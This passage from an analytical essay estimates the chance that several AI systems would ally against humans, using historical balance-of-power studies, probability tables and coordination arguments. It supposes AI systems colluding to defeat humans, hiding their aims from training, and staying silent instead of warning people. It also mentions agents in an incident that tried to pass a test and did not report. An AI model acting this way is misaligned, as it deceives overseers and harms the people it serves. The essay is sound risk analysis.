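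But the land-power finding covers only great powers, and an AI system that its developer can switch off is much weaker than a great power. Its weakness makes it more like one of the small German states that joined Napoleon, so Schroeder's survey may be the better starting point for present systems. If systems become stronger and harder to switch off, the land-power finding could become the better guide, and a forecaster would then have to change sources instead of applying a single historical rate.

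Neither the statistical tests nor the attack on Hugging Face can settle the choice. The tests do not show what share of states balance, and the attack mainly involved copies of one model that were trying to pass a test.

All the historical studies are also limited as a guide to AI because no state in them was designed by the power it might have to resist. Developers choose what their AI systems learn and can discard those that behave badly, so the systems in use are not a random sample of possible ones. If training works well, an alliance against humans should be less likely than the history suggests. If training mainly teaches systems to hide their aims, the observed rate of cooperation with humans will be too high to use as a forecast.

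### From one system's choice to joint action

Even a reliable rate for individual systems would not be a forecast of an alliance, because an alliance of all the systems can be unlikely even when each one is likely to join. Suppose each of five AI systems would join an alliance against humans with a probability of 0.8. If they decide independently, the chance that all five join is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If the individual probability is 0.5, that chance falls to 0.03.

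AI systems with similar training would probably not decide independently, a point Zvi Mowshowitz makes in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, his reply to Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that people keep some balance of power because each person can be in only one place, has limited abilities, eventually dies, and coordinates unreliably with others. AI systems would lack most of these limits, and many would be instances of the same model. If one had a reason to join an alliance, the others would probably have it too.

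An alliance may also succeed without all five systems, because three might control enough computers, money or weapons to defeat humans and the other two systems combined. The table gives the chance of an alliance under different assumptions. In the middle column, there is a 50% chance that the systems' shared training makes them all make the same choice, and otherwise they decide independently.

| Individual probability and members needed | Independent | Half the time alike | Always alike |
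|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, all five | 33% | 56% | 80% |
| 0.8, at least three | 94% | 87% | 80% |
| 0.5, all five | 3% | 27% | 50% |
| 0.5, at least three | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Shared training makes an alliance of all five systems much more likely, but it can make an alliance of at least three less likely. Suppose each system has an 80% chance of joining. If the five choose independently, there is a 33% chance that all of them join and a 94% chance that at least three do. If they always choose alike, both chances are 80%.

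The number of members an alliance needs depends partly on what the other systems do. If two systems stay out and say nothing, three may be enough. If either of them warns humans in time, the alliance may need all five, and the first and third rows apply. Diversity then protects humans considerably, since five independent systems that each have a 0.8 probability of joining have a 67% chance of including at least one that refuses. Goldstein recommends building AI systems with a wide range of architectures because systems that think differently may find it harder to coordinate. But a refusal helps humans only if the system reports what it knows, and none of the agents in the July incident did.

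The choice of historical evidence matters more here than it does for a single decision. A forecaster might read Walt's "great majority" as 0.8 and Schroeder's "exception" as 0.2, although neither scholar gave those figures. If the systems decide independently, the chance that at least three of the five join is 94% with the first figure and 6% with the second.

Using 0.8 in this way also misreads Walt, whose count excludes states that joined no alliance. If half of the AI systems would stay out, and 80% of the rest would join the alliance against humans, each system has a 0.4 probability of joining it. The chance that at least three of the five join is then 32%, and the chance that all five do is 1%.

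These calculations also treat each system's willingness as fixed, when it probably depends on what the others do. Goldstein borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of twenty faces one man with six bullets. The mob can overpower him, but nobody wants to be among the first six, so it fails unless its members can coordinate. A system might likewise refuse to start an alliance but join one that already had three members. The probability of 0.8 could then be right for the last system to join but far too high for the first.
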